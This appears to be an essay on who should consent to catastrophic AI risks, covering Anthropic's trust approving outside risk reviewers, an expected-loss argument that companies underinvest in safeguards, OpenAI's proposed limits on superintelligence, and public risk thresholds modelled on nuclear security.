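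Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board and is at some distance from its managers, has been able since April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to the company. Reviewers are more credible when managers cannot choose them alone, but the people who would die in a catastrophe did not choose the trustees who approve them.

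There are practical reasons to let companies decide which risks to accept, since they know their models best and can stop a dangerous training run within the hour, while a parliament might take a year. But a company can lose no more than its own value. Suppose a developer worth £500bn runs a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing £10tn of damage. The expected loss to society is £100m, but the developer's own expected loss is £5m. If it counts only its own loss and applies a disproportion factor of 10, it will spend at most £50m, so it will refuse an £80m safeguard that would remove the whole risk.

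OpenAI's leaders have accepted part of this argument. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes a company blog post saying that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to set security requirements for developers and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company also proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit, beginning with the ability to monitor a model reliably.

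In that proposal, OpenAI would have society decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but does not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It suggests measuring the gap with perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and with other tests. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories cannot easily compare their scores and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code, so a limit based on such figures would leave the developer in charge of accepting the risk.

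Governments have a better claim to decide which risks their citizens accept, but secrecy weakens that claim because voters cannot object to a risk they don't know about. Nuclear security partly addresses this problem. The public knows that a design basis threat exists, who approves it and which law requires it, but not how many attackers it assumes. A government could similarly publish the level of harm from AI that it will not accept and who decides whether a model stays below it, while keeping jailbreaks and weaknesses in the defences secret.

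No single government can consent for people in other countries, who would share the harm from a pandemic or an uncontrolled model. An international limit would be fairer but could take years to agree on. Until then, an engineer, a company or a regulator should be able to halt a dangerous run without asking anyone else, because others can usually recover the time and money lost to a mistaken halt. But proceeding past a threshold for catastrophic risk needs approval from a public body that would not profit from it.
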